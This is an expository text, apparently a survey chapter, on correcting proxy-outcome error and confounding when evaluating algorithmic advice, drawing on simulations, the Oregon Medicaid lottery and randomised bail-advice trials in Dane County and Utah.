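Suppose a patient is outside the programme, α = 0.1, β = 0.4, and the model predicts a risk of 0.3. The squared-error loss should be 0.49 if she has high need and 0.09 if she doesn't. The surrogate loss is 0.81 if her cost is high and 0.01 if it is low. If she has high need, her cost is high with probability 0.6, so the expected surrogate loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. If she doesn't, it is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The surrogate loss is wrong for individual patients, but its average is right both for patients with high need and for those without.

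The remaining difficulty is that patients with a given decision may not resemble everyone else. The method gives each of them a weight:

w(x) = P(D = d) / P(D = d | X = x)

In the stroke example, half of all patients went untreated, including 10% of group A and 90% of group B. An untreated patient in group A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and one in group B gets 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. With these weights, the 100 untreated patients in group A count as 500, and so do the 900 in group B, which restores the equal mix of the two groups in the whole population.

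Together, the weights and the surrogate loss give the quantity the developer wanted:

E[w(X) · ℓ̃(f(X), Y) | D = d] = E[ℓ̃(f(X), Y(d))] = E[ℓ(f(X), Y*(d))]

The first equality holds because consistency and the absence of unrecorded confounding let the recorded proxies of cases with decision d stand in for everyone's Y(d), once the weights make the mix of those cases match the whole population. Positivity ensures that the weights never divide by zero. The second equality holds because the surrogate loss for each true outcome averages to the loss we would compute from that outcome, provided the error rates don't vary with the features.

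The algorithm splits the data into three parts:

1. On one part, estimate the two error rates for decision d.
2. On another, train a model of the decision from the features, which gives the propensity scores and so the weights.
3. On the last, take the cases with decision d and train the risk model by minimising the weighted surrogate loss.

To waste less data, developers can repeat the procedure with the parts in different roles and average the results. To estimate the effect of the programme, they train one model for each decision and subtract one model's predictions from the other's.

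The error rates have to come from outside knowledge. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that noisy labels alone can't identify them, because different combinations of error rates and true risks produce the same records. The trial's figures of 35% and 48% fit both a helpful programme with the error rates above and a harmful programme with no errors. Guerdan and colleagues use anchors, the earlier assumptions about the lowest, highest or average true risk. Each decision now needs its own pair, and some will be harder to justify than others. For example, even if some patients are certain to become very ill without the programme, an effective programme may leave nobody certain to become ill with it.

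### Simulated cases

The simulation by Guerdan and colleagues described earlier had 60,000 cases and a single feature. As the feature increased, the chance of treatment rose from 15% to 85%. The proxy contained errors only for untreated cases. The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting the true outcome without treatment at each of the five pairs of error rates. The models with known error rates and weights used the true values from the simulation.

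| What the model learned from | α₀ 0%, β₀ 40% | α₀ 10%, β₀ 30% | α₀ 20%, β₀ 20% | α₀ 30%, β₀ 10% | α₀ 40%, β₀ 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's proxy outcomes | 54% | 53% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| Everyone's true outcomes | 62% | 61% | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Untreated cases' proxy outcomes | 51% | 68% | 75% | 68% | 62% |
| Surrogate loss, estimated error rates | 72% | 65% | 67% | 68% | 66% |
| Surrogate loss and weights, both estimated | 69% | 66% | 67% | 68% | 65% |
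| Surrogate loss, known error rates | 67% | 68% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Surrogate loss and weights, both known | 74% | 73% | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Everyone's true outcomes without treatment | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The bottom row is the benchmark because it uses outcomes no real developer could have. With known error rates and weights, the full method came within two to five points of it. Models trained on everyone's outcomes stopped improving after about 20,000 cases, because more data only made them better at predicting a mixture of the risks with and without treatment. They did not exceed 62% even when the true outcome was measured perfectly.

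The results are much weaker with estimated error rates. Re-weighting added between five and seven points when everything was known, but made little difference or slightly worsened results when the developers had to use estimates. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated weights made training less stable. With estimated rates, the full method clearly beat simple training on untreated cases only when one error rate was zero and the other was 40%. The setting was also favourable, because the error rates did not vary with the feature.

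### Oregon's insurance lottery and a job-training programme

For a more realistic test, Guerdan and colleagues used two randomised experiments. In the first, Oregon used a lottery in 2008 to offer places in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The researchers used 58 features of each of 12,994 people living alone to predict whether a doctor would diagnose a new chronic condition within a year. The "treatment" was winning the lottery, although only about 30% of winners enrolled. The second experiment compared 297 people in the National Supported Work programme's job training group with 425 in a control group, and the outcome was later unemployment.

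The team then altered the data in known ways. They flipped some recorded outcomes in the untreated groups. To imitate non-random decisions, they removed lottery winners with incomes above the poverty line from the Oregon training data, and added 2,490 better-off people from a general survey to the job-training controls. They tested the models on randomised cases with the original outcomes. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for one person, so they compared each model's estimate of the average effect with the effect found in the experiments.

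When given the true error rates, the corrected models did about as well as a model trained on uncorrupted outcomes. A model that separated the two decisions but ignored measurement error was often far off. Models that ignored the decision always estimated an effect close to zero. This looked accurate in Oregon, where winning the lottery raised diagnoses by only 1.5 percentage points, but not for job training, which lowered unemployment by 7.7 points.

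Re-weighting again made no visible difference. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their neural networks were flexible enough to learn the risks for every kind of person without it. Weights matter most when a model is too simple to fit everyone well, because they affect which cases it fits best. Coston and colleagues had also found no clear gain from re-weighting on real data.

The method worked well when the error rates came from the minimum and base-rate anchors, but poorly with any pair that included the maximum anchor, which assumes that someone is certain to have the outcome. In Oregon, the highest risk predicted by a model trained on the original outcomes was 0.85 without the lottery place and 0.81 with it. A developer who assumed that the riskiest lottery winner had a risk of 1 would conclude that β₁ was 0.19, even though the winners' outcomes contained no added errors.

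If the other anchor is right, this mistake divides every risk by the true maximum. For someone whose risk is 30% with or without the place, the corrected figures would be 35.3% without it (30 / 0.85) and 37.0% with it (30 / 0.81). This false effect of 1.7 points is larger than the lottery's real average effect. Guerdan and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had the original outcomes, which a developer with only a proxy would lack.

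The Oregon test also uses diagnoses as the true outcome. People with insurance may see doctors more often and so get more diagnoses without being any sicker. Part of the 1.5-point rise may therefore be an effect of insurance on the records, not on health, which is the same kind of error the method is meant to remove.

### Patients the assumptions do not fit

Guerdan and colleagues assume constant error rates to concentrate on the effects of decisions, and they accept that the assumption can be unreasonable, including in the hospital programme. When it is wrong, the correction can seriously misstate individual patients' risks. Suppose half the patients outside the programme live near the clinic and half live far away. All have a 50% chance of high need and α is 0.1, but β is 0.2 for those nearby and 0.6 for those far away. The recorded risks are 45% and 25%. Correcting both with the average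 β of 0.4 gives 70% and 30%, so the gap between patients with the same chance of high need doubles from 20 to 40 percentage points.

The two corrected risks still average 50%, which is right, so a test based on average effects, like those in Oregon and the job-training programme, would miss the problem. Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing corrections for error rates that differ between groups. With two groups and two decisions, that means estimating eight error rates.

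They describe the assumption of no unrecorded confounding as probably the most demanding. In the clinic, suppose that half the patients look ill to the doctor. Of these, 70% would have high need without the programme and 50% with it. For the other half, the figures are 30% and 10%. The programme again lowers need by 20 points, but the doctor now enrols 80% of those who look ill and 20% of those who don't, rather than tossing a coin. High need then occurs in 42% of enrolled patients and 38% of those not enrolled. Applying the right error rates to the patients' costs recovers exactly those two figures, so the programme still looks harmful, though now only because of confounding.

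An unrecorded factor that affects the decision and the proxy but has no connection with the true outcome is less troublesome. For example, the doctor may prefer patients who keep appointments, and their illnesses may be more likely to show up in the bills. The formal assumptions exclude this, but the correction still works if the analyst measures the error rates separately among enrolled and unenrolled patients, and if those rates don't vary with the recorded features. The correction uses only the rates, so the dispute over why enrolled patients had different ones matters only because the answer affects whether the rates vary with a recorded feature. A separate pair of rates for enrolled patients is enough if closer supervision affected everyone alike, but not if the difference arose because enrolled patients had higher past costs, since the rates then vary with a recorded feature.

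### Measuring the target for some patients

A validation sample can replace anchors, but it has to cover both decisions. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) describes an earlier correction by Shu and Yi as using a simple random validation sample and assuming the same error rates for every treatment and feature. That correction would give the false increase of 26 points in the clinic's trial. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) builds on their work for trials where the people with accurate measurements are not a representative sample.

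Estimating rates for each decision takes a lot of data. A random sample of 1,000 patients from the hospital programme would include only about nine who were enrolled, so the hospital would have to sample enrolled patients separately. Crayton's experiments compare how often language models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up prompts. The prompt corresponds to the decision, and an automatic scorer supplies the proxy. In a check of 288 responses, 48 for each prompt, the scorer agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. With so few responses per prompt, even differences this large could be due to chance.

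The scorer measured 11.3 percentage points more unsupported claims with a prompt that confidently stated the thing existed than with a neutral one. Correcting this difference with error rates for each prompt gave 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to use. Applying the reference labels directly to 300 matched pairs of responses gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The direct comparison needed about six times as many labels for the two prompts, but its interval was narrow enough to show a difference. The reference labels came from another language model, so they may also contain errors.

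With random audits, the clinic can use such labels without assuming anything about how the proxy's errors vary. It could pick 100 patients at random from each half of its trial and have doctors assess their need. On average, the assessments would show that cost understates high need by 15 points without the programme and overstates it by 18 points with it. Correcting the recorded shares for those gaps gives 50% without the programme and 30% with it, even if the errors depend on distance, age or anything else. Social scientists call one version of this method design-based supervised learning. With a proxy as poor as this one, though, the result is hardly more precise than comparing the 200 assessed patients and ignoring cost.

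Doctors' assessments can also be wrong. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adds another stage to correct for this. Two people label each case in the random audit, and an adjudicator settles the label for a random subset of those cases. The adjudicated cases are used to correct the two labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct the proxy. The method extends to estimates of treatment effects that adjust for propensity scores. It still assumes the adjudicator is right, which is reasonable when the label describes a document's contents but doubtful when it describes a patient's need over the coming year.

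### Several proxies in place of the target

When nobody can measure the target, several imperfect proxies may be enough. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (Guo, Ghassami and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind latent class analysis to treatment effects. With three proxies, the analyst can in effect solve for the error rates separately for each decision and each combination of recorded features. The proxies must be independent of one another among patients with the same true outcome, decision and features. The analyst also needs some outside knowledge to tell which hidden category is "high need", because the method separates the categories without labelling them.

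In simulations with yes-or-no variables, the true effect was about 0.59. Treating one proxy as the outcome gave an estimate of about 0.47, while the new method gave 0.59 with samples of 200 to 1,000 cases. The new method's variance was nearly three times that of an analysis with the true outcomes. With continuous proxies and features, it was about 30 times as large, even with 1,000 cases. In that setting, an estimate of an effect of 0.45 would typically be off by about 0.16. The simulated proxies were independent in the way the method requires, so these results show how much variance the method adds when its assumptions hold.

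Proxies often share causes of error, as bills, diagnoses and prescriptions do when patients can't get to the clinic. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, present a method that allows labels from several language models to share a source of error as long as the recorded features capture it. In the clinic example, the analyst would need to record distance and access to transport. With more than three proxies, the analyst can also test the independence assumption statistically. Egami and Shin see their method as complementary to those that need accurate labels for some cases but make no assumptions about the proxies' errors.

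All these methods assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the true outcome. Proxy methods can sometimes handle such a factor too, by treating it as the hidden variable. *Functional Estimation under Proxy-Based Full-Law Identification* (Guo, Ghassami and colleagues, 2026) allows several hidden variables at once, each with its own three proxies, but requires the hidden variables to be independent of one another given the recorded ones. Its conditions therefore allow a hidden confounder or a hidden outcome, but not both when one causes the other, as when a patient's unrecorded frailty causes her unrecorded need.

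*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of no unrecorded confounding and calculates a range for the difference in performance between two policies. Suppose doctors test 50 of 100 patients for a disease, and a proposed model would replace ten of those 50 with ten others. Of the ten it would drop, two had the disease and eight did not, so the model makes six more correct decisions than the doctors on those ten. The ten it would add have no test results, and could shift the comparison by up to ten decisions either way. The other 40 untested patients don't affect the comparison, because the doctors and the model treat them the same. The model would therefore make between 4 fewer and 16 more correct decisions than the doctors. Calculating a range for each policy separately and then subtracting would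 give a wider range, from 44 fewer to 56 more.

The shorter range depends on the test results being right. If two of the eight dropped patients with negative results really had the disease, the model's advantage on the dropped patients would fall from six correct decisions to two, and the range would run from 8 fewer to 12 more.

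## Choosing what to randomise in an experiment

Many of the corrections so far depend on assumptions about why a case received its decision or why its outcome was recorded. An experimenter can avoid some of these assumptions by randomising a variable. Randomisation removes the arrows pointing into that variable but, as in the clinic's trial, keeps the arrows pointing from it to other variables.

The table lists five things an experimenter can randomise when an algorithm advises a judge or doctor. J is the person who decides, as in the example of the strict and lenient judges, and V is whether someone carefully checks the true outcome.

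| Randomised variable | Arrows removed | What the comparison identifies | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision (D) | X → D, U → D and J → D | The effect of the decision on the recorded outcome, and the recorded risk under each decision | Proxy error, and outcomes that go missing after the decision |
| Whether the decision-maker sees the advice (R) | Any arrow into R, such as U → R if doctors open the score only for patients who worry them | The effect of showing the advice on decisions and recorded outcomes | Confounding between decision and outcome, and proxy error |
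| The content of the advice (D_A) | Any arrow into the choice between two versions of the advice | The effect of showing one version instead of the other | Whether either version is better than no advice |
| Who decides (J) | Any arrow into J, such as X → J if a clerk sends worrying files to an experienced judge | The difference in results between decision-makers | The private information behind each person's decisions, and proxy error |
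| Which cases get a careful check (V) | Any arrow into V, such as D → V if doctors examine only enrolled patients | The proxy's error rates, separately for each decision | Confounding, and outcomes under the decision not taken |

Courts sometimes randomise J without an experimenter, as they did in Washington, D.C., for 1,003 drug defendants. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) re-examines those defendants' rearrests.

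### Randomising the decision, or recording what led to it

Randomising the decision itself lets researchers answer the most questions, but a court can't decide someone's liberty at random. A programme with too few places can hold a lottery among the people right at the cut-off, which is called a tie-breaking design. Liu and colleagues cite an early use of this design to evaluate compulsory employment services like those described earlier. The lottery identifies the effect only for people at the cut-off, and those far above it may respond quite differently.

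Another option is to record everything that influenced the decision instead of randomising it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. The file contained the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up. For a random set of defendants, it also contained a risk assessment. The researchers obtained all of this for 9,855 cases. If nothing else affected the decisions, adjusting for the file closes every back-door path between decision and outcome.

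The adjustment is the weak point because the officer's account is free text, and the team adjusts for a language model's internal representation of it. If that representation loses a detail that both influenced the judge and predicts rearrest, the detail still confounds the results, even though the researchers have the original account.

### How randomised advice reveals a change in errors

Randomising whether the judge sees the advice is easier to justify than randomising the decision itself, because a human still decides every case. However, the judge's private information affects the decision, and nobody learns how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a trial can still measure whether the advice changes how often judges make mistakes.

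Let D = 1 now mean detention and D = 0 release, so Y(0) is whether the defendant would fail if released. A judge can make a false negative error by releasing someone who fails, or a false positive error by detaining someone who would not have failed. The trial records the false negatives but not the false positives.

The method requires random assignment of the advice, with some cases in each arm. It also requires the advice to affect the outcome only through the decision, so the diagram has the arrows R → D → Y but no arrow R → Y. This second requirement fails if the judge tells a defendant his score and he behaves differently as a result. It can also fail if the advice leads the judge to add a condition such as drug testing and the analyst's D covers only release and detention. The advice in one case must also not change the decision in another. The method makes no assumption about what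 else influences the judge.

Because a coin toss decided who saw the advice, the share of harmless defendants, meaning those who would not fail if released, is the same in both arms apart from chance:

P(Y(0) = 0 | R = 1) = P(Y(0) = 0 | R = 0)

In each arm, harmless defendants are either released or detained, so

P(Y(0) = 0, D = 0 | R = 1) + P(Y(0) = 0, D = 1 | R = 1) = P(Y(0) = 0, D = 0 | R = 0) + P(Y(0) = 0, D = 1 | R = 0)

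The second term on each side is the unknown rate of false positives. Rearranging gives the difference between the two unknown rates in terms of released defendants only:

P(Y(0) = 0, D = 1 | R = 1) − P(Y(0) = 0, D = 1 | R = 0) = P(Y = 0, D = 0 | R = 0) − P(Y = 0, D = 0 | R = 1)

If judges who see the advice release 20 fewer harmless defendants, they must be detaining 20 more harmless defendants. Adding this change in false positives to the change in false negatives gives the change in the overall error rate.

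Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases. Judges release 700 defendants without the advice, and 140 of them fail. They release 650 with the advice, and 110 of them fail.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and failed (false negatives) | 140 | 110 | −30 |
| Released and did not fail | 560 | 540 | −20 |
| Detained but harmless (false positives) | Unknown | Unknown | +20 |
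| All errors | Unknown | Unknown | −10 |

The advice therefore lowers the error rate by one percentage point. The rate could fall from 24% to 23%, if judges without the advice detained 100 harmless people, or from 34% to 33%, if they detained 200.

This calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. If detaining a harmless person is ℓ times as bad as releasing someone who fails, the advice changes total harm by −30 + 20ℓ per thousand cases, so it does more harm than good when ℓ exceeds 1.5.

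Chance could also hide the one-point improvement. With 1,000 cases in each arm, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to +5 points. A trial would need nearly 80,000 cases in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, although adjusting for recorded features could reduce that number. Liu and colleagues expect many trials of decision tools to be too small, because effects in social settings tend to be modest.

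The same cancellation occurs when an experimenter or a court's lottery randomises who decides. Of the hundred defendants with identical files in the earlier example, the strict judge released 50, of whom 14 failed, and the lenient judge released 90, of whom 34 failed. The lenient judge made 20 more false negatives. She also released 20 more harmless people (56 against 36), so she made 20 fewer false positives. Their error rates are therefore equal, and an analyst could establish this without knowing that each judge made 38 mistakes.

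### When failures go unrecorded

The derivation assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. Suppose that 40% of failures in each arm go unrecorded. Without the advice, the records then show 84 failures and 616 released defendants who apparently did not fail. With the advice, they show 66 failures and 584 released defendants who apparently did not fail.

| Change due to advice, per 1,000 cases | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
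|---|---|---|
| False negatives | −30 | −18 |
| False positives | +20 | +32 |
| All errors | −10 | +14 |

The estimate changes from an improvement of 1 point to a deterioration of 1.4 points, even though the randomisation was perfect and the recording was equally poor in both arms. Each unrecorded failure counts as a harmless person correctly released. There are more of these errors where judges released more people, so the advice seems to have prevented more justified releases than it did. The apparent benefit would vanish if just one failure in six went unrecorded.

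Researchers who know that 40% of failures are missing in each arm can divide the recorded failures by 0.6 to get the true number. But the missing share may differ between the arms, for example if the advice leads judges to order closer monitoring.

A trial can deal with this by randomising V as well. Researchers could randomly choose, from each arm, 200 released defendants who appear not to have failed and look for hidden failures, perhaps through confidential interviews. If the defendants answered honestly, the researchers would expect to find about 18 failures without the advice and 15 with it. Scaling these up gives the missing 56 and 44 failures. But the check would add nearly as much uncertainty to the estimate as the trial already had. It also can't help with the detained defendants, who had no chance to fail.

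### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges saw the PSA in randomly chosen cases. The analysis covers interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

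| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). But judges granted 705 signature bonds in each arm, so seeing the PSA changed who received one with almost no effect on the total.

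The error rate did not change significantly for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Unrecorded offences are unlikely to have made a real improvement look like a deterioration here. That happened in the invented example because the advice also reduced the number of releases. If both arms have the same number of releases and offences go unrecorded equally often in each, the missing records would only make a change look smaller. The size of the trial is a bigger limitation, because each arm had fewer than 1,000 cases and an improvement of two or three points could easily have gone undetected.

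The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, but its recommendation is known for every case. When the PSA and the judge agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In the arm where judges did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond, and their behaviour is on record. If 10 of them were later arrested for a violent crime, about the 5% rate in the whole sample, the PSA would have been right about those 10 and wrong about the other 185, making 175 more errors than the judge. Another 89 people got cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, so nobody knows how they would have behaved with a signature bond. Even if the PSA was right about all 89, it would still have made 86 more errors than the judge, or 9 per hundred cases.

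The actual analysis also uses the other arm to narrow the range. For violent crime, the PSA alone had a significantly higher error rate than the judges because it would have imposed cash bail on many people who did not need it. This pattern was particularly strong for non-white arrestees. For missed court dates, the data support the judges over the PSA only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date.

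Ben-Michael and colleagues made the same comparison with Llama 3, an open language model. They gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judges and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The result dates from 2024 and remains in the published version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). We can infer little from it about the much stronger models of late 2026. Testing one of those wouldn't require a new trial, because the method needs only a recommendation for each old case, and the interim data are public.

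The ranges are less useful where judges are harsher than the algorithm. In the Utah trial, judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they did. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released without bail, so a range for the PSA alone could be up to 92 points wide. Imai and colleagues can give a single figure instead of a range only by assuming the files contain everything that confounds the judges' decisions.

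That assumption also lets them look beyond the error rate, which doesn't account for the effect of cash bail. In the Dane County analysis, imposing cash bail on someone who would commit a crime without it counts as correct, even if the person pays and commits the crime anyway. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups: those whom bail would stop, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would not be rearrested either way, and those who would be rearrested only because of the bail. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to. The team therefore values each decision as a sum of two parts, one for the outcome with bail and one for the outcome without it. The average value then depends only on how common each outcome is, not on how often particular pairs of outcomes occur in the same person.

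### Would the results hold outside the trial?

The same Dane County judges decided cases with and without the PSA. If they learned its patterns and applied them to cases where they could not see it, the two arms would become more alike and the trial would understate the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only first arrests and cite earlier evidence that the PSA's presence in one case did not affect the next. Using only first arrests prevents a defendant from appearing twice, but judges could still learn gradually across defendants. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores a related problem by modelling how judges respond to scores and simulating the Dane County trial with cases assigned to different judges.

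An experimenter could instead randomise which judges have the tool, as the employment pilot described earlier did with caseworkers. This reduces spillover between cases but leaves far fewer independent units to compare, because a county may have only a handful of judges.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a score shown in only some cases may attract more attention than one shown in every case, so the response may fade when the trial ends. They add that effects can shrink as a programme grows. One digital health programme they cite did well in a pilot but not in a larger trial, where a limited staff served each patient more slowly as patient numbers rose.

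The small effect in Dane County is not unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when a judge receives its advice. The review is mostly about the United States and is not based on an exhaustive literature search.

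Unlike the general diagram, their framework includes a variable for noise, such as fatigue, that affects the judge's prediction but has little to do with the outcome. Advice could reduce this noise even if it contains only information the judge already has on file. A trial that randomises R would include this benefit in its estimate but could not separate it from the benefit of new information.

The rules for responding to advice also matter. Liu and colleagues describe a 2011 Kentucky law that asked judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without financial bail or explain why not. Albright (2019) found that judges became more lenient after the law, but that White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with similar scores. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than a trial, but it suggests that a recommendation may have more effect if judges must justify rejecting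 it than if they can ignore it.

### Varying the content of the advice

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomised the content of advice at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 based on each applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. For each of 19,545 applications, a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw.

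Deliberately giving some applicants a worse score than they deserved would have been indefensible. Neither model was clearly better than the other, so the design avoids this problem by randomly choosing which model's score the officers saw for each applicant. The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by about two points on average. Among these applicants, comparing those whose higher score the officers saw with those whose lower score they saw gives the effect of a more favourable score.

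Showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions hardly depended on which model's score officers saw, and that effects larger than about one point are unlikely. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, and the confidence interval extends to 1.1 points, so the data don't rule out a one-quarter increase in an applicant's chances. There was also no sign of a benefit among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and who had better chances of admission.

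Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the scores influenced the decisions. A simpler explanation, shown in the diagram, is that the application (X) affects both the score and the decision, so admission rates would rise with the score even if no officer looked at it. Only the randomised comparison removes this fork, and it showed little or no effect.

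Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have ignored the scores altogether, or used them but discounted small differences. The experiment can't show which happened. Since every applicant had a score, it also can't show whether having scores changed who got in. Its outcome was the decision itself, which the university records for everyone. This avoids proxy error and missing outcomes, but doesn't show whether the decisions were good.

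*CNS-Obsidian* (2025) used the same kind of randomisation in a medical trial that compared a language model built from neurosurgical publications with the general-purpose model GPT-4o. Neurosurgeons, trainees and other clinicians consulted an assistant through a chat window, and software chose one of the two models at random for each new conversation. The clinicians did not know which one they had. A difference in answer quality can therefore be attributed to the model and not to the kind of clinician or patient. But both arms had an assistant, so the trial can't show whether clinicians do better with either model than with no assistant.

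Chat also adds an arrow, U → D_A, that the general diagram lacks, because the clinician writes the question and can mention a patient's odd gait or a colleague's doubts. These details could make the advice more useful than a score computed from the records. Chat also complicates the analysis, because the first answer affects what the clinician asks next. The later questions and the length of the conversation are therefore effects of the randomised model, and adjusting for them could introduce bias.

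If an experiment randomises by conversation, a clinician who dislikes an answer can start a new conversation and may get the other model, so one patient's treatment could depend on both models. Researchers who want to compare patients' outcomes could avoid this by assigning one model to each patient.

### What laboratory studies leave out

Laboratory researchers can randomise almost anything, because their participants' decisions affect nobody. But the cases they use often lack the causal relationships that create problems in practice. Of the 72 experiments that Guerdan and colleagues reviewed, 66 left out proxy error, unrecorded information and the effects of decisions.

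Each of the other six looked at one complication. Two studies of house prices gave people information that the model lacked, and one study of toxic comments examined disagreement over the labels. A hiring study examined selection bias, and two studies of judicial decisions looked at considerations other than risk. None of the 72 studies deliberately varied the effect of the decision on the outcome or studied two sources of bias together.

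An experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) shows why this matters. Participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well students would do. The researchers varied what participants learned about how well a statistical model and human forecasters performed. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who had made the same mistake, a tendency now called algorithm aversion.

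The researchers controlled what participants saw, so the effect of that information on their confidence is well identified. But the experiment left out much of the diagram of a real admissions office. An office sees results only for students it admits (D → S), so it would notice weak students the model had recommended but never strong ones the model had wrongly rejected. Officers may also learn something in an interview that the model lacks (U → D). Abandoning a more accurate model is a mistake in the laboratory, but in an office it could be a sensible response to such information. Guerdan and colleagues note that no experiment had yet separated justified doubts about a model from mere aversion.

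Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave people the same eight facts from an American census dataset that the model used, and asked them to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000. They tested whether showing people the model's confidence led them to follow its predictions more often when that confidence was higher. The guesses had no effect on anyone's income, so confounding and selective labels do not arise. Guerdan and colleagues expect the findings to apply best to similar tasks, such as estimating house prices.

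They may not apply to the clinic's programme. Suppose a patient lives far from the clinic and rarely gets there, so a model gives a 95% probability that her costs will be low. That prediction may well be correct but misleading about her need for care. A nurse who has learned to trust confident predictions would then be more likely to overlook her. In the census task, the recorded income was the target, so trusting confident predictions carried no such risk.

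More recent experiments fill parts of the gap. The 2026 study by Guo, Gotz and Wang, described earlier, examined how people choose a proxy, but not how they use it to make decisions. In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, experts made real decisions and read recommendation letters that the models did not have, but the experiment did not follow the students afterwards.

A laboratory experiment could vary several of the missing arrows at once. Researchers could invent pupils, fix how each would do with and without tutoring, and let participants' choices determine which result occurs. They could randomise whether participants see a teacher's note that the algorithm lacks, and whether the recorded results miss some failures. Because the researchers would have set both potential outcomes, they could count every error directly, including the false positives that courts cannot observe.

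## Testing the diagram and bounding what it leaves uncertain

An analyst with existing records can't set the causal relationships in advance, as a laboratory researcher can, and has to check whether the records fit the diagram. The records often fit more than one diagram. The strict judge in the earlier example released 50 of 100 defendants with identical files, and 14 of those 50 failed. Two diagrams that differ by only one arrow both explain these results.

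| | Without U → D | With U → D |
|---|---|---|
| How the judge chooses among identical files | In a way unrelated to risk | Partly by what he notices in court |
| Failures among the 50 released | 14 | 14 |
| Failures among the 50 detained, if he had released them | 14 | 26 |

The diagrams differ only in what they imply about people whose behaviour nobody saw, so more records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. The same was true of the two models of the clinic's programme described at the start.

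### What the records can refute

The arrow can be tested with a second judge. Suppose a lottery assigns cases to judges, and the judge (J) affects the outcome only through the decision. If judges went by the file alone, the only path from J to the outcome on release would be J → D ← X → Y. Looking only at released defendants opens the collider D, but comparing people with the same file closes the path at X. The diagram without U therefore implies that released defendants with the same file fail equally often, whichever judge released them. In the example, the failure rates were 28% for the strict judge and 38% for the lenient one. In a large sample, that gap would refute the diagram.

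The gap doesn't show which part of the diagram is wrong, because it could also arise if the lenient judge set conditions that changed how people behaved, which would add an arrow J → Y. Equal rates would prove even less, because two judges who reacted to the same demeanour and released the same people would have equal failure rates even though both used private information.

Random assignment can be tested, because with no arrow from X to J, each judge should see a similar mix of cases. If each judge heard 400 cases, and 30% of one judge's defendants had an earlier conviction against 42% of the other's, a fair lottery would be very unlikely to produce that gap. But an analyst who compares 40 features should expect about two to differ at the usual 5% significance level by chance, so the size of the differences matters too. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods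 with Data from a Product Release*, checked an experiment in which Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for randomly chosen devices. Only one recorded characteristic differed between the two groups by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, and it was only slightly above that threshold.

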